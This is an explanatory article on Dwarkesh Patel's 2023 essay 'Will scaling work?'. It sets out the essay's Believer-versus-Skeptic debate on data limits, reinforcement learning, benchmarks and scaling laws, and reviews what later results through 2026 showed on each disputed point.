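# Dwarkesh Patel's "Will scaling work?" (2023): a written debate between a believer and a skeptic

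## The essay and the question it asks

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview show called the Dwarkesh Podcast, published the essay *Will scaling work?* on 26 December 2023. It is about whether artificial intelligence will reach human level if companies keep making large language models bigger. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to continue text; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Scaling means making these models bigger by training them with more computation, more text and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Patel wrote most of the essay as a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. He then gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040.

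AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and authors define it in different ways. Patel has in mind AI that can "automate most cognitive labor and speed up further AI progress". The first heading of his essay is "When should we expect AGI?", and he asks whether scaling will work in order to answer that question. He expects such AI by 2040 or much sooner if scaling keeps working, but otherwise he thinks the path to it is far longer and he cannot tell what it would be. Scaling, as he uses the term, covers more than size. He writes of "LLMs++", language models plus whatever improvements researchers add to them, so a new training method counts in the Believer's favor as long as the result is still roughly an LLM. His forecast has since changed considerably. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

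### Why an invented debate

Patel made up the two characters "to think through both the pro and con arguments about scaling", so the dialogue was a tool for his own thinking as well as a way to present the subject. He put the Skeptic's chances of being right at 30 percent, so writing the Skeptic's lines required him to steelman, or state the strongest version of, a view he thought was probably wrong.

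Patel came to the subject as an interviewer, not a researcher. He started his podcast, then called The Lunar Society, as a computer science student. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), an entry in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, called the show one of the most deeply researched podcasts on AI and "vital listening" for people who work on it. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, from an episode of the show, and reports what researchers at the large labs told Patel in conversation.

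Writing was also a way for Patel to improve his interviews. In *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update* (2024), he wrote that many important questions are too hard to answer off the cuff in a recorded conversation, and that his AI interviews had been "far better" since the scaling essay. He wondered whether to spend two weeks before each interview writing up his own view of the most interesting question in the guest's field, and then ask the guest to explain why it is wrong.

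Near the end of *Will scaling work?* Patel half apologizes for having written it. His day job is podcasting, he says, and the people who could write something better can't because of "either confidentiality or opportunity cost". By his account the labs had mostly stopped publishing, since any insight might help a competitor build AGI first. A friend at one lab told Patel he missed winding down with a pile of papers, as he had done as an undergraduate, because nobody was publishing anything worth reading. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model at the time, fits this account, since it gave no figures for the model's size, data or training compute.

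Given this secrecy, Patel assumed that what he did not know would, on balance, make him expect AGI sooner. That is plausible if labs mainly hide methods that work, but they can also hide expensive failures. He later gave less weight to what the labs were hiding. In *The mission*, a strategy document from December 2025, he wrote that there are "not that many secrets" and that the labs' researchers and chief executives are only a couple of months ahead of everyone else.

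### The field in December 2023

Betting on scale had only recently become respectable. The essayist Gwern Branwen, one of its early advocates, described the change in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, first written in 2022. When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, a model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, many readers scoffed that training something so big for moderate gains on tests was a waste. Two years later, Branwen still called scaling "a minority paradigm" that most deep-learning researchers ignored and many disliked. That changed with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a later note, Branwen compares the launch to Sputnik because it led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to merge the company's two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and set them to building a competitor, Gemini.

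When Patel published the essay, GPT-4 had been out for nine months (he wrote eight). Google had announced Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, on 6 December but had not yet released it. Patel wrote that the other labs had "only just" built models as good as GPT-4. Researchers had therefore had very little time to find out what could be done with a model that capable.

When the essay came out in 2023, no company had released a model trained at scale to reason by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries a task and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The first, OpenAI's o1, came out in September 2024. Labs already used reinforcement learning with human ratings as the reward to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive, but outsiders could only guess whether it could make a model better at mathematics or programming. Patel's two characters agree that there was no public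 evidence of success at scale, but disagree about what to conclude from that.

### The concepts behind the debate

Both characters talk in the shorthand of the field, and much of what they say is arithmetic. **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual estimate. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and another four to work out how to adjust it. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

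C ≈ 6 × N × D.

DeepMind, for example, trained its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Patel writes such numbers in programmers' notation, so "1e35" in the essay means 10³⁵. This is the Skeptic's figure for the FLOP needed to train a model that could write a scientific paper.

An **order of magnitude**, or OOM, is a factor of ten. The essay puts GPT-4 at 100 times the scale of GPT-3, or two OOMs. Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000, and the Skeptic complains that people hear it as a factor of five.

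**Loss** measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69; if it gave one tenth, the loss is about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss. Researchers often convert this average into perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla on a set of Wikipedia articles, against 7.75 for Gopher, an older DeepMind model. They advised some caution about the comparison because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which may have included some of the test material.

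A **scaling law** is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and compute are not limiting factors. Their fitted exponent for compute is 0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. The essay's characters count in orders of magnitude because each equal percentage reduction in loss requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

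How far such a curve can be trusted beyond the data is another matter. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending but noted that it must flatten somewhere, since loss cannot fall below zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical fits and not as theorems, because different experimental conditions give different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues built a floor into their version:

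L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here A, B, α and β are constants that they fitted to their runs. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E stays the same however large the model becomes, because language is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. Patel calls E the "irreducible loss" and, in his conclusion, supposes that a model which reached it could do most cognitive work.

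The **Chinchilla rule**, from the same paper, is a way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of it into parameters, so that ten times the compute would mean a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, with 100 times the compute going to ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and over four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better on the large majority of their tests, and its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

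Developers do not always follow the Chinchilla rule. It minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is a reason to train a smaller model for longer. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the recommended amount, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes. Patel considers the opposite case, in which a developer has too little text. He grants in a footnote that departing from the rule could make up for a slight shortage, but not one of five orders of magnitude. Data would have been a secondary worry under the older recommendation, but the Chinchilla rule requires much more text with every increase in compute, so the supply of human writing could limit scaling.

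One way around that limit is **synthetic data**, text that a model produces for its own training or another model's. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems and a checking program accepts 50. Those 50 can be used as new training material. In **self-play**, a version of this approach, a system improves by competing with copies of itself. The standard example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, where the check on quality is who won. **Reinforcement learning** can use checks of this kind to improve performance. In the essay's example, a model gets a long mathematical proof right once in 100 attempts. Training rewards that success and makes the steps behind it more likely, so the rate rises to 10 in 100 and later to 90, and the model then moves on to harder problems. The characters use the three terms loosely and often interchangeably. A win is easy to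 recognize in a game, and they disagree about whether any such loop works outside games.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. The essay mentions MMLU most often. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school chemistry to clinical knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. In the comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, Gopher 60.0 and Chinchilla 67.6, while human experts averaged 89.8. Scaling laws predict loss, not benchmark scores, though a lower loss has usually come with higher scores. The essay's second debate is about whether high scores amount to intelligence.

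### How the text is laid out

The essay is short, and its audio version runs just under 26 minutes. It has a few lines of introduction, followed by the three debates. The first, "Will we run out of data?", is about whether synthetic data can make up for a shortage of human text. The Skeptic opens and closes it. The second, "Has scaling actually even worked so far?", centers on what benchmarks measure. The third, "Do models understand the world?", is about what a program must have learned to predict text well. The Believer opens and closes the second and third debates.

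Patel then drops the characters ("Enough with the alter-egos") and gives his own view and his odds. An appendix covers two topics that he says he does not understand well enough to tell what they imply for scaling. Both characters discuss the first, insight-based learning, which is the ability to take in a new idea at once and see everything else differently because of it, as a child might on hearing that the sun is at the center of the solar system. Only the Believer discusses the second, whether the evolution of primate brains is itself a case of successful scaling. The essay ends with seven footnotes. In three of them a character continues the argument, so part of each side's case appears only in the notes.

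## The arguments of the Skeptic and the Believer

### The data shortfall

The Skeptic's main argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay is that there isn't enough text in the world for scaling to reach human-level AI. The target is an AI reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper, because the Skeptic thinks an AI would need at least that much ability to take over AI research. Training one would take 10³⁵ FLOP. Patel does not show the steps from there to a shortage of data, but he assumes the Chinchilla rule in a footnote, which is enough to reconstruct them. Compute is 6 × N × D and the rule sets D at 20 × N, so

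10³⁵ = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N².

That gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ parameters and 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tokens.

The supply is far smaller. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. By high quality they meant text that had passed some filter, such as books, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that many readers had recommended. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A 2024 update, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, restates the old figure as about 10 trillion tokens. The Skeptic's AI would need 58,000 times that much, which the essay rounds up to five OOMs. (The update also raised the stock itself to 300 trillion tokens, which would cut the shortfall to a factor of about 1,900.)

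Adding low-quality text would not close the gap. Villalobos and colleagues thought that a worldwide effort lasting years might collect 10¹⁶ words if it recorded every text message, phone call and video meeting. The Skeptic's AI would need about 46 times as many.

The Skeptic grants that developers can stretch the supply of data by finding algorithms that learn more from each token, adding images and video, training on the same text several times, or presenting it in a better order. But the Skeptic argues that these are one-off gains, while the demand for data keeps growing with compute.

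### Where the figure of 10³⁵ comes from

The estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP rests on the Direct Approach, a method Barnett and Besiroglu developed at Epoch AI in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). Scaling laws predict loss, but nobody knows what loss a model needs to do science. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore converted loss into how much of a model's writing a judge must read before being confident that a human did not write it. They reasoned that if a model can keep up the imitation for the length of a scientific paper, it is probably about as competent as the people who write papers.

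The conversion works as follows. Any loss above the irreducible loss E comes from differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and these differences are what give the model away. An ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, gains on average L − E units of evidence from each token. To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units. Human judges are slower by some factor s. The number of tokens that they must read is then roughly

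k ≈ s × 2.2 / (L − E).

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, 10³⁵ FLOP brings the loss to within about 0.004 of its irreducible minimum. An ideal judge would need about 550 tokens to tell such a model's text from human writing, and a person ten times slower would need 5,500. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* puts the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, so the calculation roughly agrees with the Skeptic's figure.

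The result is very sensitive to s, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's staff gave a median guess of 53 in an internal poll. Under the fitted law, halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times the compute, so raising s from 10 to 53 lowers the compute requirement by four to five orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu called their estimate "highly speculative".

They also presented it as an upper bound, because passing for a human expert is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A Go program, for instance, can play superbly in a style that no human would use. Automating science may take much less compute than imitating scientists perfectly. An outside review, *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), likewise describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. In July 2023, five months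 before Patel's essay, Epoch AI adjusted its model for this by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by five sevenths. That reduces 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³², and the Skeptic's data shortfall to a factor of roughly 2,000.

A reader raised this point in the comments on Patel's essay on 29 December 2023. The reader wrote that the Skeptic's sentence was "almost the opposite of the truth" because it turned "at most" into "at least", and was puzzled that Barnett and Besiroglu, whom Patel thanks for their comments, had not corrected it. The reader compared training a model to imitate finished papers to teaching mathematics by showing students proofs with the endings cut off and making them type the rest at full speed, with no chance to think or fix mistakes.

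Another commenter replied that Patel had meant 10³⁵ as an estimate, not a minimum. This commenter added that the true figure could be even higher, since the scaling laws come from internet text and not from scientific reasoning. The first reader conceded that they had probably misread the sentence and mostly withdrew the criticism, but still asked Patel to clarify the wording and thought the real requirement was probably far lower.

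The Skeptic's argument is somewhat weaker either way. If 10³⁵ is a ceiling, five orders of magnitude is the largest shortfall the method supports. But developers couldn't make up even a 2,000-fold shortfall by reusing text a few times.

### The Skeptic on self-play and reinforcement learning

If human text runs out, models must generate the rest of their training data. The Skeptic says one obstacle is evaluation because, unlike a game of Go, a new piece of reasoning has no win condition. The Skeptic adds that LLMs can't yet correct their own reasoning.

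Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found good evidence for that in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer questions, review their answers and try again. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but in some, the researchers had used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Their result applies to models without outside feedback, and doesn't settle what happens when a program can check the answer, as with computer code or formal proofs.

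The other obstacle is the amount of compute that search requires. Systems of this kind often explore a tree of possible next steps and run the model again at each branch. The Skeptic says AlphaGo needed a staggering amount of compute just for Go, and this search would have to cover "the space of all possible human thought". That would be in addition to the nine OOMs of extra compute that the Skeptic thinks the model itself requires.

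The Skeptic is equally doubtful about reinforcement learning (RL). Training on human ratings can bring out abilities that a model already has or suppress unwanted ones, and so can Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles. But the Skeptic says nobody has shown that RL can increase the underlying abilities. The Skeptic also argues that a new architecture would need to bring a bigger gain in sample efficiency than the move from LSTMs, a type of neural network from the 1990s, to transformers, the design behind today's LLMs. That move took more than 20 years, even though the easiest discoveries had not yet been made.

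The Skeptic also takes the size of the shortfall as a sign of a deeper problem. By the essay's estimate, models have already been trained on as much data as a person would see in 20,000 years, and they still reason poorly. Five more orders of magnitude would make that two billion years. The Skeptic argues that if models are not generalizing from the data they have, more data may not help, just as no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon.

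### The Skeptic on benchmarks

The Skeptic accepts that loss has fallen predictably, and that models already predict the next token better than people do, but that isn't what people want them for. The Skeptic's question is whether lower loss brings general ability, and the Skeptic thinks the usual benchmarks can't show this. The essay quotes three questions picked at random from MMLU, including one about who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. A model trained on the internet can answer such questions from memory. Even on these tests progress seemed to be slowing, since Google had reportedly trained Gemini Ultra with almost five times GPT-4's compute and got nearly the same scores.

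The models did badly on harder tests. The Skeptic's main example is SWE-bench, on which GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 4.8%. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 real problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and must change the code so that it passes the project's tests. A typical project has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the human programmers' fixes changed 33 lines on average.

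The scores in the essay are inflated because the researchers gave the models the files that needed editing. When an ordinary search tool chose the files, Claude 2 solved only 1.96% of the problems. (To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 on only a quarter of the problems.) These low scores support the Skeptic's claim that models struggled to pull together complex information. They are weaker evidence about whether models could do a job for a month, which is what the Skeptic has in mind, because the models in these tests wrote a single change and could not run the code or try again.

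The Skeptic's other example is the "reversal curse". A model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, yet fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, to rule out earlier exposure. It correctly answered between 50% and 97% of questions that followed the order of the training text, and almost none in reverse.

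The essay overstates this by saying the model "doesn't understand" the relation. Berglund and colleagues found that models reverse a fact correctly when it appears in the prompt. The failure is in what they learn from training text, so it is better evidence of poor sample efficiency than of an inability to reason.

### The Believer on data

The Believer draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. If the size of the internet is the only obstacle to a human-level mind, then intelligence must be surprisingly easy to build. A few hundred lines of code describe the basic structure of an LLM. Much of its training text is "irrelevant e-commerce junk", and predicting the next token has little to do with the work people want from it. Yet this crude method produced GPT-4 at a cost the Believer puts at 0.03% of Microsoft's yearly revenue. Microsoft took in about $212 billion that year, so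 this is a little over $60 million, close to Epoch AI's tentative guess for the training run. Since progress has been this easy, the Believer would not be surprised if synthetic data simply worked too.

The Believer argues that this training had not worked yet because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until a model sometimes succeeds, and models had only just become good enough. Once training has raised a model's success rate from 1 in 100 to 90 in 100, the Believer expects it to move on to harder tasks, such as from 500-line changes to a program to 1,000-line ones. By then, the Believer expects, the model will also be able to criticize its own failures. The Believer compares this loop to human evolution after the invention of language, when each generation had to become smarter to understand what others were saying.

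All this requires some way to tell good attempts from bad. The Believer argues that a model can judge imperfectly as long as it is better at judging attempts than at producing them, and that GPT-4 clearly is, as anyone can see by asking it to explain what is wrong with a piece of reasoning. In a footnote, the Believer adds that a judge no smarter than the model might even be preferable, because a much stronger one may reject everything, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

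The results of Huang and colleagues count against this claim, at least for the models of 2023. Being a somewhat better judge is also not enough when correct attempts are rare. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, it passes 8 right attempts and 198 wrong ones, so the model would be training mostly on mistakes. The Believer's example works much better with a test suite or a proof checker that lets almost no errors through, which may be why both of its cases come from mathematics and programming.

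The Believer also cites insiders. Almost all the researchers Patel spoke to at the big labs were confident they would get self-play to work, though they wouldn't say how, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told him that data probably wouldn't be a blocker. The Skeptic dismisses this as "vibes" from people with an emotional or financial interest in the outcome.

### The Believer on trends and money

The Believer's best evidence that scaling works is how predictably performance had improved with compute. Benchmark scores had risen steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and researchers could predict loss to several decimal places across million-fold increases. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The Believer says a trend that has lasted for eight orders of magnitude will probably last for eight more, and by then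 models should be good enough to speed up AI research.

The Believer suggests that Gemini's results may reflect Google being behind OpenAI in its algorithms. GPT-4, the Believer points out, overcame the limits that skeptics had named in advance, including a lack of common sense that the psychologist Steven Pinker had found in ChatGPT a month before GPT-4 came out. The Believer also asks why a hard ceiling on deep learning, if there were one, would lie between mediocre and advanced reasoning and not somewhere lower.

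The Believer also thinks there is plenty of room to keep scaling. GPT-4 was only a 100-fold scale-up of GPT-3, and the world could afford to scale up another 10,000-fold before spending 1% of its GDP on a model. GPT-4 cost about $60 million, so a 10,000-fold scale-up would cost some $600 billion, or roughly half a percent of world output in 2023. Countries have spent larger shares of their GDP on new technologies before. British railway investment reached 7% of GDP in 1847, and American telecommunications companies invested over $500 billion in their networks in the five years after a 1996 law opened the industry.

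The Believer estimates that better algorithms, better chips and new ways to train models after the first stage would add about as much again. The resulting model, which the Believer calls GPT-8, would perform like GPT-4 scaled up 100 million times. Millions of copies of it could then work on GPT-9.

The Skeptic and the Believer are close on compute. The Skeptic says nine more orders of magnitude are needed, and the Believer expects the equivalent of eight. Epoch AI's requirement assumes 2023 algorithms, so later efficiency improvements count toward it. But money and chips can't supply the missing text, so the Believer's plan still depends on synthetic data.

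### Prediction, compression and brains

In the third debate the Believer argues that predicting the next paragraph of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* takes an understanding of the gene-centered view of evolution, and that continuing a new short story takes an understanding of its characters. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into a limited number of parameters. The most efficient way to compress a physics textbook, according to the Believer, is to understand the physics. The essay offers two pieces of evidence:

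- Models that train on computer code become better at reasoning in ordinary language. The Believer concludes that they have found a logical structure that the two share.
- Researchers trained a small transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. They could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internal state as it read a game.

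The Othello result is the more direct of the two because it shows a model of the board inside the network. (The essay refers to the network's weights, but these stay fixed while it reads the moves, and only its activity changes.) Othello is still a small world with simple rules, as the Believer acknowledges by calling it a "toy" setting.

The Skeptic replies that a product of compression is not itself intelligent. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and a student who has learned relativity is not smarter than Plato for knowing more physics. An LLM is the product of compression by gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss. A good compression is therefore little evidence that the model can make new ones. The Skeptic also doubts that gradient descent could find something like relativity, because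 the right equations are surrounded by countless similar ones that are all equally wrong, and no series of small improvements leads to them.

The Believer answers that technology often comes before theory. Engineers built steam engines a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics. Chipmakers kept finding ways to extend Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, although no law of physics required that growth.

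In the appendix, the Believer uses brain evolution to argue that scaling can produce intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain of its size. In rodents, larger brains gain far fewer neurons for their mass. Primate brains seem to have a design that scales well, as transformers do compared with LSTMs, and human intelligence may largely result from scaling it up. The Believer says that a chimpanzee's mistakes would look worse than the reversal curse, yet a brain three times larger with some fine-tuning overcame them. The analogy makes it more plausible that scale alone can produce large gains, but it can't establish whether transformers are a design of that kind.

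### Where the two really disagree

Much of the dialogue is about matters on which the characters agree or could easily compromise. Four disagreements remain:

- Can RL and synthetic data replace human text? Both characters accept that the answer decides a great deal. The Skeptic would have to give way if RL taught a model to solve problems that it could not solve before, however many attempts it had.
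- Does lower loss mean more general ability? The Skeptic accepts the scaling curves but thinks they measure something that nobody needs. To the Believer, better prediction requires better understanding.
- What do benchmarks measure? The Believer counts steady gains on a wide range of tests. The Skeptic would be impressed only by tasks that are long or truly new, such as those in SWE-bench or in ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles.
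- Why do models need so much more data than people? The Skeptic says that they fail to generalize, and that gradient descent makes only small adjustments where a child can take in a new idea at once. The Believer says that people start with a genome shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and expects larger models to learn more efficiently. As evidence the Believer cites "grokking", in which a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly begins to generalize after much more training.

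## What has been learned since 2023 on the points in dispute

### Data and reinforcement learning

The Believer expected reinforcement learning (RL) to progress quickly once models could sometimes solve problems whose answers a program can check. The Skeptic thought RL would only bring out what a model could already do, and that searching for good answers would take an impossible amount of compute. Results in mathematics have mostly supported the Believer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the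 equations of fluid flow.

The Skeptic was right that such searches use a great deal of compute. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, which comes to a century of machine time if they all ran for the full 88 hours. But OpenAI could afford it. Proofs also suit RL unusually well, because a program can check them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

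One way to isolate what RL adds is to compare models that predicted text equally well before it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own loss curve (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, according to a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply (oaoage 2026, *Anthropic の研究*). Yet they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to RL. For scale, on a related index from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scored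 162.

The deeper disagreement is whether RL lets a model solve problems that it could not have solved before in any number of attempts, and higher scores don't settle that. In June 2025 The Decoder, a news site, reported an analysis suggesting that reasoning models such as o3 probably had no abilities beyond those of their base models, the versions that have only been pretrained. Yue, Chen and colleagues had tested this on smaller models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. The base models could also easily predict the RL-trained models' answers, which Yue and colleagues took as a sign that the base models could have produced those answers themselves. This second finding is weaker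 evidence, since a wordy answer is also easy to predict one token at a time.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. So the Skeptic's claim seems to hold for short RL training but to fail, at least on some tasks, when training goes on long enough.

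The proofs of 2026 don't fully settle how much RL contributed, because ten thousand agents working for days can make a very large number of attempts. Pretraining had also improved by then. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki writes that groundbreaking mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. The proofs therefore can't be due to RL alone. A lab could settle the question by giving the base model the same tools and number of attempts as its RL-trained successor.

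RL is also an inefficient way to learn. In pretraining a model learns something from every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a model therefore gets between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information from each hour of training. But the jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that a little of the right information can make a model much more capable.

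### Whether the text ran out

The shortage of text the Skeptic predicted hasn't stopped progress, partly because nobody has trained a model with anywhere near the 10³⁵ FLOP the Skeptic had in mind. Most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed this in December, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 10²⁶ FLOP, a billionth of the Skeptic's figure, the Chinchilla rule calls for only about 18 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates the stock of text at 300 trillion.

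Developers now use far more text than that. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) say that the leading models use up to 100 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. With compute held fixed, a ratio 100 times higher means ten times the tokens and a tenth of the parameters, so a 10²⁶ FLOP model would need about 180 trillion tokens, slightly less than the stock.

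Patel and Han also tried to measure the contribution of better data to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, the newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, meaning a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Newer model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were mostly independent.

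This result supports the Skeptic's view that data matters enormously, but the experiment used up to ten million times less compute than a leading model. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may help small models more, because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. They add that better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show. They also did not test synthetic data. Labs use it widely, but if it can't replace new human text in pretraining, progress from better data will stall, because filtering can only improve a fixed collection so much. The most informative next step would be a much larger experiment that adds synthetic text to a fixed set of human text.

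### Lower loss and general ability

The Believer expected general intelligence to emerge as loss fell, while the Skeptic suspected that loss measured something nobody needs. OpenAI's figures allow a better test than either had in 2023, because they give every model's loss on the same text, which comes from OpenAI's own codebase and was kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, compared with 0.76 for the model that began to produce important mathematics. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These small changes separate an unreliable chatbot from a system that can do research mathematics. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks real-world performance.

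Loss doesn't track capability perfectly. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876), but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with 149 for o3. oaoage notes that three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it can't measure what reinforcement learning adds later.

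People also can't tell from a model's loss which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but the Skeptic could fairly ask which ones.

Loss has also fallen at a very uneven rate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the 13 models in OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted one straight line to the period before February 2026 and another to the period after, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. On these lines, loss fell by 0.022 a year in the earlier period and 0.156 a year in the later one, about seven times as fast. At the earlier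 rate, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

The acceleration may come from clearing a backlog. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary research improvements arrived together, along with computing power that had been waiting for them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms, and METR's trend line steepens at almost exactly that date. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat". It fits the timing well, and it would mean that the recent pace can't last once the backlog is gone.

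The measurement is also in doubt. Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the earlier line look too flat.

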